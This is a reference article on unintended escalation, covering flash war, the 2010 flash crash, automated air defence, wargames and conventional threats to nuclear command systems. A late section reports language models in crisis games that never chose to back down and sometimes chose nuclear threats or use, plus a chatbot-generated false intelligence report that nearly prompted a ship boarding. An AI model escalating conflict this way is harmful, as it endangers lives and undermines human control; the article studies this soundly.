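# Flash war, machine-speed escalation and cyber-nuclear entanglement

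## Unintended escalation and the 2010 flash crash

Unintended escalation occurs when a war grows beyond what the governments fighting it planned or wanted. The gravest form between nuclear-armed states is a conventional war that ends in the use of nuclear weapons, although neither side set out to use them. Recent writing concentrates on three mechanisms. Automated forces might react to one another faster than people can intervene, which Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a "flash war". Conventional attacks might hit dual-use systems, such as early-warning satellites, which serve both nuclear and conventional operations. And a state that fears a cyberattack on its weapons, or fears losing its own access to an enemy's networks, might act while it still can.

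Escalation can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent. In deliberate escalation, a government widens or intensifies a war on purpose, for instance by bombing a capital it had so far spared in order to force a settlement. Accidental escalation starts with something that nobody in authority ordered, such as a missile malfunctioning, a pilot hitting the wrong building or a local commander exceeding instructions. In inadvertent escalation, commanders order an action and it goes to plan, but the other side responds as though they meant to escalate the conflict when they did not. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) gives the example of a state that disperses its mobile missiles so that they will survive an attack, which its opponent may take for an aggressive move. Better locks and training reduce accidents but do little to prevent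 inadvertent escalation, because everyone involved has followed orders.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that detect an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the term "C3I", which also covers intelligence. The hardware he lists includes ground-based radars and transmitters, communication aircraft, and satellites for early warning, communication and surveillance.

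In the American system, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Some minutes later, when the missile has climbed above the horizon, ground-based radars track it and provide a second reading based on different physics. Officers at a warning centre compare the two readings, judge whether the attack is real and estimate where it is heading. If they think it may be real, they bring the president into an emergency conference with senior commanders, who set out the options. To order a strike, the president proves his or her identity with a code. A command centre then sends a short coded message by several routes to missile, submarine and bomber crews, who check it against their own codes before launching.

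A missile from a silo on another continent takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the coast can take half that time or less. In that time, the country under attack has to detect and assess the launch, decide how to respond, send the order, and get its own missiles out of the ground. Its leaders have perhaps ten minutes for the decision if the attack comes from distant silos, and very little time if it comes from a submarine nearby.

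The deadline matters only if the state wants to fire before the warheads land. Under this policy, called launch on warning, a state launches its missiles once its sensors report an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. The policy is attractive because the enemy knows where the silos are, and an accurate warhead can destroy the missiles inside. But leaders must decide on sensor data alone, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. A government confident that enough of its forces would survive, especially submarines at sea, can wait to see whether the attack was real.

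### Crisis instability

Crisis instability is the pressure in a crisis to use nuclear weapons first, for fear of losing the ability to use them. Acton thinks it is the most likely route to escalation if American conventional strikes damaged Chinese or Russian command systems, because the target might expect attacks on its nuclear forces to follow. Even then, he expects nuclear threats sooner than nuclear use.

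A simple rule helps to show where the pressure comes from. It is this reference's own illustration, not a formula from the strategic literature. Let p be a state's belief that a disarming attack is under way, L what it loses by waiting if the attack is real, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. The state acts early when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from acting. Solving for p gives p > C / (C + L), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L. If C is ten times L, the state must be more than about 91% (10/11) sure before it acts. If C equals L, it must be more than 50% sure.

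L counts only the damage that early action would prevent, because some of the damage from an attack would occur anyway. For a state with submarines safely at sea, L is small and the threshold is high. A state with a few missiles in places its enemy has mapped may believe that waiting means losing all of them, which lowers its threshold. Some events affect both sides of the rule. A strike on a warning radar, for example, makes a disarming attack seem more likely and leaves the remaining missiles more exposed.

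C, however, is enormous for almost anyone, because a state that acts on a false alarm starts the nuclear war it feared. If C is a hundred times L, the threshold rises to 99%, which is one reason to doubt that fear of disarmament would often be enough on its own to bring about nuclear use. But the rule treats p as a known number, when in practice it would be a guess made under stress, and it leaves out the option of waiting for better information. With an hour to decide, a leader could wait for more data that might reveal a false alarm. Launching on warning leaves little time for that. Each side's beliefs also affect the other's, since precautions that one side takes because its p has risen will tend to raise the other's p.

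### The crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" plays on the "flash crash", a sudden collapse and recovery of American share prices in 2010. Scharre draws the comparison in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), adding that battlefields lack the automatic safeguards that halt trading in markets.

Accounts differ on how far the market fell. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by over 9% in five minutes. The joint report by US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gives a smaller sudden fall. According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the main indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they dropped a further 5–6% within minutes.

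Traders had been nervous since the opening over bad news about European government debt. Offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., New York time.

At 2:32 a mutual-fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about twenty minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the group had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

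High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought much of the first batch. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. In those few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the market's volume. Volume had jumped partly because these firms were buying and reselling so much. Because the program aimed to sell 9% of volume, it sold faster in response, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

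Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in fifteen seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard was triggered when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, threatened to carry the E-mini outside a range of six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price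 steadied and soon began to climb. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

By then, individual shares were in a separate crisis. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to trade had set their systems to stop after a large price move, so that staff could check for faulty data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. Each pause made sense for the firm, but so many firms paused at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that dealers post to satisfy a formal duty. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

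Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close. They were a small part of the trading in that period, as over 98% of shares traded at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

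### Disputes about the cause

The regulators blamed a large, badly executed sale in a market already short of buyers. The most detailed study of the traders supports them. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every regular E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts, and classed 16 of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. Their combined holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during the four days, far too few to absorb the 75,000 on sale. So the crash did not require the fastest machines to malfunction or change their behaviour.

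Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) add a further condition in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They present what they call suggestive evidence that the arbitrage that normally keeps prices aligned across markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge, in a plain-language account of this research, reports that the shares whose prices first diverged across trading venues were also the first to crash.

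The CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, had contributed to the market conditions behind the crash. He used spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others see supply or demand that does not exist. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), one of his programs typically placed five sell orders slightly above the lowest price on offer and shifted them whenever the market moved, usually within half a second, so that they would hardly ever execute. On 6 May he switched it on about 14 times, and while it ran his orders made up on average over 20% of all offers to sell.

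Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one count of spoofing, the second for conduct on a single day in March 2014. The plea agreement does not describe him as the cause of the crash. In a parallel civil settlement, however, he admitted the regulator's allegations, including that he had contributed to the crash (CFTC, 2016). In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

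Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation against the full millisecond-level record of E-mini orders and judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. Offers to sell had piled up in the preceding hour at prices well away from the market, as his technique would produce, but such imbalances had almost no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that some trading programs were designed to detect these imbalances and reacted to them, because the programs are private and the day's trading cannot be rerun. The large sale in a thin market remains the better-supported explanation, with Sarao as a possible contributor.

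The cause of the recovery is not settled. The regulators credited the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that published reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began, and that prices began to recover just after the feed started labeling those reports as delayed. This happened shortly after the pause, so the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. They present this explanation as preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the main factor.

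### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts trading after a sharp price move. American exchanges had used market-wide breakers since the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was not large enough to trigger them. Regulators therefore added breakers for individual shares. MarketWatch reported that if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop across all American markets for five minutes. The rule began as a pilot covering the S&P 500 companies in June 2010, and was extended to the larger Russell 1000 index and some exchange-traded funds in September. The SEC also approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel, because firms unsure whether their trades would stand had been reluctant to trade.

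Unlike these breakers, the pauses that trading firms had built into their own systems removed buyers while sell orders kept coming, which deepened the fall in individual shares. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together and gave them all time to revise their orders. It could do this because, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out, the exchange activates the breaker and individual traders have no say. Smaller flash crashes have happened since, including one in 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House.

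## How automated forces could escalate faster than people can intervene

No authority can halt fighting between two states at war the way a stock exchange can halt trading, and Scharre's argument about flash war depends on this difference. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets out most of the argument, and Scharre later developed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on global problems.

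### From faster reactions to lost control

Scharre measures the danger of an automated system by the damage it can do after it starts to go wrong and before a person corrects it. How long the correction takes depends on the person's role. A person "in the loop" approves each attack before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it, usually some time after the error begins. A person "out of the loop" learns of the error too late to intervene. The faster the system works, the more harm it can do in the same amount of time.

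A side that reacts faster can win the engagement, so each side has reason to speed up when the other does. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre quoted the question to 80,000 Hours to explain how an arms race in reaction times could pressure even commanders who would rather keep people involved. But he does not think the United States and China are in an arms race over military AI in the usual sense of abnormally high spending, since Bloomberg estimated that AI took up about 1% of the American defence budget.

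People then drop out wherever they slow the system down. Warships have had an automatic mode against incoming missiles for decades, because a crew may not be able to respond in time. Scharre compares this with chess. In 2016, a person working with a computer could still play better than a computer alone, but with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected people to need more time to contribute as computers improved, until they added nothing however long they had. Chinese scholars use the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making. Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2021), warned that competition might make it seem necessary to let machines take over at that point, even though people could then lose control of escalation and find the war harder to end.

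Rivals keep their algorithms secret because an enemy who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". Each army can therefore test its systems only against its own guesses about the enemy, and two systems that passed every test could still interact in a way that neither side's engineers foresaw. Orders may also be harder to give to machines than to people. A government can tell a ship's captain to defend the ship without starting a war, and trust the captain to work out what that means in practice. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he is not sure machines would understand the consequences in the same way.

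If the exchange gets out of hand, no outside arbiter can call "time out", as Scharre puts it.

A short calculation, which is not Scharre's, helps to separate the effect of speed from the effect of the rules the machines follow. Suppose that each side's systems answer every attack with r attacks on average, and that each reply takes t minutes. After T minutes the exchange has gone through T/t rounds, and each attack in the first round has led to

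r^(T/t)

attacks in the latest one. Let r be 1.5, and suppose commanders need ten minutes to understand what is happening and order a halt. With a reply every five minutes, there are two rounds and the exchange grows to 2.25 times its first size. With a reply every minute, there are ten rounds and it grows to about 58 times. But if r is below 1, the exchange dies out, and faster machines only make it die out sooner. Real magazines run empty and real commanders change the rules as they go, so these figures are not a forecast. They do show that a flash war needs systems that hit back harder than they were hit, as well as systems that are quick. Scharre's argument is mainly about quickness.

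### Hyperwar as an advantage to be won

In a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, John Allen and Amir Husain described much the same future with a very different emphasis. Allen was a Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan, and Husain headed the AI company SparkCognition. They defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People would set broad aims, and machines would make the thousands of decisions needed to achieve them. Allen sat on SparkCognition's board, so both men had ties to a business that might benefit from such a shift.

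Part of the argument rests on two fictional stories about a destroyer. In the first, set in January 2018, hackers disable the ship's sensors without being noticed, a swarm of autonomous weapons attacks, and the captain has to abandon ship within minutes. In the second, set in May 2027, an AI system blocks the intrusion in microseconds and warns the rest of the fleet. The captain releases a defensive swarm with a hand gesture, and the ship survives with casualties. Afterwards he reflects that almost every step that needed a human decision put the ship at risk.

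In the second story, a person still makes the decisive choice when the captain releases the swarm, using authority his superiors gave him in advance. But neither story covers the crisis beyond the ship. Allen and Husain call for a discussion of the morality of hyperwar, but they do not ask how the two governments would limit or end the fighting. They expect the side whose machines decide and act together most quickly to have the "decisive edge." If both sides build such machines, the edge shrinks, and both have taken people out of the decisions. Their article is good evidence for the first step in Scharre's argument because it shows how the competitive pressure looks to someone who feels it.

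### Where the market comparison holds

Unexpected interactions seem more likely between automated forces than between trading programs, because the forces would start with less common ground. Traders on an exchange share a rulebook and a record of every order, while two navies facing each other share the laws of war and perhaps some habits from earlier encounters. Each navy follows events through its own sensors, and the two may not even agree on who fired first.

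Automated trading stays orderly partly because exchanges often halt it. Scharre reported that a handful of circuit breakers trip on an average day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

One-sided pauses deepened the crash by removing buyers, but they might work better in war, because a weapon that stops firing reduces the exchange of fire. Pausing would also leave the ship exposed to the next attack, so a commander would have to believe that the enemy's last shot was a mistake or that the ship's defences would hold.

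Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash the same day, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. Governments can still choose how to respond to a loss. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he does not expect a collision between drones to lead to full-scale war unless leaders are looking for an excuse. He sees plenty of miscalculation in past wars but no real example of an accidental war. He worries that surprising behaviour by machines would make a crisis harder to understand, and that leaders might feel they had to respond to look strong.

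The comparison is weakest on distance, because a sell order arrives almost at once while missiles and aircraft take time to travel, and better software will not change that much. In the interview, Scharre guessed that missiles might take 20 minutes to reach their targets and that an exchange of salvos might last several hours, perhaps ten. A ground invasion would take at least days. Flight time therefore sets a minimum for t in the calculation above. That minimum is lower where opposing ships and drones operate close together, as they might in the South China Sea. It also offers less protection if one side fires most of its missiles in the opening salvo, which Scharre thinks armies already have reasons to do.

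### How soon, and where first

Over the next five to ten years, Scharre expects more drones with somewhat more autonomy and a few isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Small swarms might follow in 15 to 20 years, and he expects something like hyperwar in 30 or 40. The main obstacle he described to 80,000 Hours is the armed forces, which buy equipment slowly and hold on to old roles; the US Air Force, for instance, still has its drone pilots wear flight suits.

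This timetable is therefore a judgement more about institutions than about technology. Scharre also said that AI had repeatedly advanced faster than he expected, and that things he would once have guessed for 2040 were already happening. He said armies seldom know what works until they fight, so a major war could speed up adoption considerably.

He makes an exception for cyberspace, the most likely place for the flash-war argument to apply in the near future. Russian cyberattacks have knocked out some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and he thinks a conflict between networks could unfold within minutes. Attackers and defenders there face pressures much like those on high-frequency traders, and he expects them to hand control to machines far sooner than armies will.

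### Automated air defence

Air defence has the longest record of automation in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and Scharre describes both incidents in detail.

On 24 March, a Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves also failed, a weakness the military already knew about from training exercises. The operator had to approve the shot and did so, accepting the computer's identification. The Tornado's crew died. Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

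Commanders then kept the Patriots on standby. On 2 April, one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for a shot, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, and investigators could not explain why it had homed in on that aircraft.

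These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, or 18%. But they were a tiny fraction of the possible encounters, which ran into the millions, with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. Scharre explains how both figures can be true using the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complex system where one failure quickly leads to another, even a very unlikely accident will happen eventually if the system runs often enough.

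The Patriot cases support the claim that people can be nominally in control and still defer to a machine or misunderstand what it is about to do. They give less support to runaway escalation. The operators halted their systems before the errors could repeat, and Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more aircraft. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died and the exchange went no further, but the pilot and the battery were on the same side. Air-defence systems shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft and do not automatically strike the base or ship that launched them, which keeps r low in the calculation.

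Halting fire can take minutes, as a more recent case shows. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on American jets. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. With an r of 1.5 and a reply every minute, an exchange would grow nearly eightfold in five minutes.

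### RAND's wargame

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame in which both sides had "thinking machines". Their 2020 report concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, based in Japan, has published an account of the game, which set China against the United States and its allies in East Asia.

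The American and Japanese players held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic, and the Chinese players watched. Later, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players did not understand this move, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shooting down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China then declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

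Little in this sequence depends on reactions within seconds. The missile defences on full automatic, which seem the most likely systems to start a flash war, provoked nothing. The crisis grew because one side could not interpret a move suggested by the other's AI, and perhaps because destroying unmanned craft seemed a minor step until the reply killed people. RAND's finding about speed deserves some weight, but it comes from one game with one set of players, and RAND calls the study exploratory.

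RAND also concluded, perhaps more importantly, that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement left the Americans and Japanese reacting to Chinese moves, so a commander might see the same game as a reason to automate more.

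### Crisis games played by language models

Newer experiments have large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% in games without a deadline to a third in games with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 75%.

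In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked each of eight models the same multiple-choice questions five times. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts.

Both studies test how willing the models are to escalate but not how fast, since Payne's players moved simultaneously in turns and the benchmark has no opponent. The models' inconsistency is relevant to Scharre's point about untested software, because an army that cannot predict its own AI adviser will have even more trouble predicting an enemy's. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues for calibrating AI players and running such games as controlled experiments, so that the evidence is more than anecdotal.

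### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September. According to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other.

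Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the intelligence again, found the error and called off the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. In one source's judgement, the report "almost started a war". US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

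An analyst asked the question and passed on the answer, officers planned the boarding, and officials stopped it, all at the pace of staff work. No Chinese system was responding to an American one. The incident was therefore not a flash war, and it does not show that machines can escalate faster than people can intervene. It does support the part of Scharre's argument about misplaced trust in automation, since several people acted on a machine's mistake, much as the Patriot operator had.

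Officials caught the error because they had time to check the report before the boarding. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to turn intelligence into military capability faster, while the armed forces have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. If the armed forces act sooner on the next such report, officials may have less chance to catch a mistake.

### Substitutes for a circuit breaker

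Scharre argues that without a referee, armed forces will have to build their own safeguards. The simplest is to limit where, when and at what a system may fire. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks off a zone around friendly aircraft in which it will not fire, and a person confirms each target before it shoots. A state could similarly let drones near a rival's forces shoot down an incoming missile but require a human order to attack the ship that launched it. In the calculation above, such a rule would lower r, which can stop an exchange from growing however fast the machines are.

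A state can adopt limits like these on its own, but it cannot easily prove that it has. A rule about when to fire is harder to verify than the number of missile silos, which inspectors can count, because the rule is in software that an army can change quickly and will not want to show to an enemy. Scharre made this point to 80,000 Hours about promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and it applies to conventional forces too.

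A direct line between governments, like the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, could also help. After a drone collision or a mistaken shot, one government could use it to tell the other that it did not intend an attack. The line would be of little use in an exchange that lasts seconds, and the other government might not believe the message. Scharre doubts that Soviet leaders would have trusted an American denial during the false missile alarm of 1983, because a real attacker would also have denied attacking. A government that grounded its drones while it made the call would be easier to believe.

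Some national limits might eventually become international rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. In 2020, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation thought it unclear whether the talks would produce an effective framework. It also expected autonomous weapons to be only a small part of the "thinking machines" that armies will use. Even a strict weapons treaty might therefore not cover software that only advises people, such as the chatbot in the Chinese ship incident.

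## How conventional attacks could threaten nuclear command systems

A conventional war could also turn nuclear even if people made every decision and took hours over each one. Acton's theory of how this might happen, in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), starts from entanglement, the ties between nuclear and conventional forces that let a conventional operation affect, or seem to affect, nuclear forces. The political scientist Barry Posen had warned in a 1991 book, *Inadvertent Escalation*, that large conventional attacks on nuclear forces could provoke a nuclear response. Acton focused on the command systems behind those forces, many of them in space or far from any likely battlefield. He also considered attacks on the United States, which analysts had barely discussed since the Cold War.

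Acton is mainly concerned about what he calls an "incidental attack", in which one side strikes a dual-use system to weaken its enemy's conventional operations and in doing so also damages the enemy's nuclear command system.

### Four trends

Acton gives four reasons why such attacks are becoming more likely or more harmful. One is that non-nuclear weapons have improved. During the Cold War, a state generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's command system, according to *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (Acton, 2018). Precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks can now do some of the same damage. China already has a ground-based missile that can attack satellites in low orbits. *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* (Bahney and Péczeli, 2021) says China probably also wants weapons that can reach geostationary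 orbit, about 36,000 km up, where the United States keeps important warning and communication satellites.

States also increasingly rely on dual-use systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional missions. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attacks and alert defences to incoming conventional missiles. Russia's ground-based warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia target American satellites.

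Since the Cold War, the United States has cut costs by keeping fewer backups. In 2018 Acton calculated that after retiring older equipment, the country would have six satellites for detecting a nuclear attack and four for communicating with its nuclear forces, plus a handful of radars, transmitters and aircraft. In 2014 General William Shelton, a senior American space commander, acknowledged that losing a single warning satellite could leave gaps in detecting enemy launches.

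The last trend is that China, Russia and the United States all seem to be putting more weight on attacking an enemy's command systems in their plans for conventional war. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the defence of the Baltic states as an example. NATO has few troops there and would need time to bring in more, so the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to delay a Russian advance.

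### A Russian attack on warning satellites

Suppose Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe. Russia fires conventional ballistic missiles at air bases, but American defences, alerted by infrared satellites, shoot most of them down. Russia, which is not planning to use nuclear weapons, disables several of the satellites so that more of its missiles will get through.

The United States has now also lost its earliest warning of a nuclear attack and its independent check on the radars. Acton describes two ways this loss could lead the United States to escalate.

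In a case of misinterpreted warning, American leaders wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. They might think that Russia has disabled the satellites to prevent the United States from intercepting a limited nuclear strike on American territory.

Unlike misinterpreted warning, the damage-limitation window can arise even when American leaders correctly judge that Russia is fighting a conventional war, because they may still worry that the war will turn nuclear later. American strategy includes damage limitation, which means reducing the harm of a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch and intercepting others in flight. Both tasks need sensors, some to find mobile missiles and others to guide interceptors. If Russia keeps destroying these sensors, the United States may lose the ability to limit damage before it needs it, so its leaders may feel they have to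 act while they still can.

In a preface added after publication, Acton says he does not think damage limitation would work against Russia or China, since either would keep enough weapons to retaliate. He thinks leaders might still be reluctant to give it up, partly because they might not understand how badly it would go. This part of the theory therefore depends on a guess about how leaders would judge their own forces under stress.

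Acton thinks the United States could respond with a limited nuclear strike meant to frighten Russia into backing down. He thinks it is more likely that the United States would threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use conventional weapons to attack anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia. If the United States had avoided striking deep inside Russia until then to keep the war limited, Russia might see such strikes as a major escalation.

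The Trump administration made such a threat in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, saying it would consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked nuclear command or warning systems by non-nuclear means. Acton knew of no earlier explicit American threat of this kind. He called it disproportionate because disabling satellites would almost certainly kill nobody, while a nuclear reply could start a war that killed tens or even hundreds of millions. He saw some logic in the threat if the satellites had only nuclear uses, because an enemy would then attack them only for nuclear reasons. As things stand, Russia might assume the threat is a bluff and attack anyway. The president would then have to either risk a nuclear war over satellites or back down, which would cast doubt on other American threats.

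### What the loss of the satellites implies

How much the loss should alarm American officers depends on how often they would expect it in a war with no nuclear plans behind it. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose officers start with a 2% belief that Russia is preparing a nuclear attack, and think that Russia would disable the satellites 90% of the time if it were. Let q be the chance of losing the satellites in a purely conventional war. Bayes' rule gives their belief after the loss:

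(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × q)

If officers think q is 30%, the belief rises from 2% to about 6%. If they think q is only 3%, it rises to about 38%, even though Russia's actions are the same in both cases.

Under the decision rule given earlier, even a 38% probability is too low to justify nuclear use, which would need near-certainty. But putting bombers on alert or moving missiles would do far less harm if the alarm were false, so 38% could easily justify those steps. Russia would then see American nuclear forces making preparations.

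A second loss could mislead officers further if they treated it as independent of the first. Suppose Russia also destroys the radar at Fylingdales in Britain, which Acton identified in 2019 as the only American ballistic-missile warning radar likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional missiles. If officers apply the same percentages again, their belief rises to about 16% when q is 30%, and to about 95% when q is 3%. But a single Russian plan to defeat missile defences would explain both losses, so the second should add much less to their belief than the first.

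Agreements not to attack command systems can make the problem worse when someone breaks them. According to *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024), Washington and Moscow generally accept that interfering with NC3 is destabilizing and could signal a coming nuclear exchange, but Washington and Beijing have no such understanding. Such an understanding probably makes attacks rarer, but it also lowers q, so an attack that does happen is more alarming. The 2018 threat could have a similar effect if American officers assumed it would deter any purely conventional attack on the satellites.

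### When China or Russia is the target

American strikes on Chinese or Russian command systems are more likely to cause crisis instability than Chinese or Russian strikes on American ones, because China and Russia both fear a disarming first strike. For now, the United States has much less reason to fear one from either of them.

Suppose instead that the United States bombs Russian early-warning radars because they could help Russia attack American satellites. Russia could take this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao write that Russia might respond by dispersing mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert or issuing nuclear threats. American leaders might then suspect that Russia was about to strike first. Acton, Li and Zhao think that in extreme circumstances Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to scare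 the United States into stopping.

The United States could also hit nuclear forces by mistake. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some other Chinese missiles come in nuclear and conventional versions that look alike. Operations against China's attack submarines could also seem to threaten the submarines that carry its nuclear missiles.

China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but dispersing its missiles could alarm the United States just as Russia's precautions would. The pressure on China would increase if it adopted launch on warning, because it could launch in time only if its sensors survived. Acton thought China was more likely to adopt launch on warning temporarily in a crisis than to keep it in force every day.

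### Russian and Chinese experts

American analysts had dominated this debate, so the Carnegie Endowment asked Russian and Chinese specialists to assess the danger and compare their views with those of colleagues in their own countries. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) presents the results, which drew partly on anonymous interviews with officials and officers.

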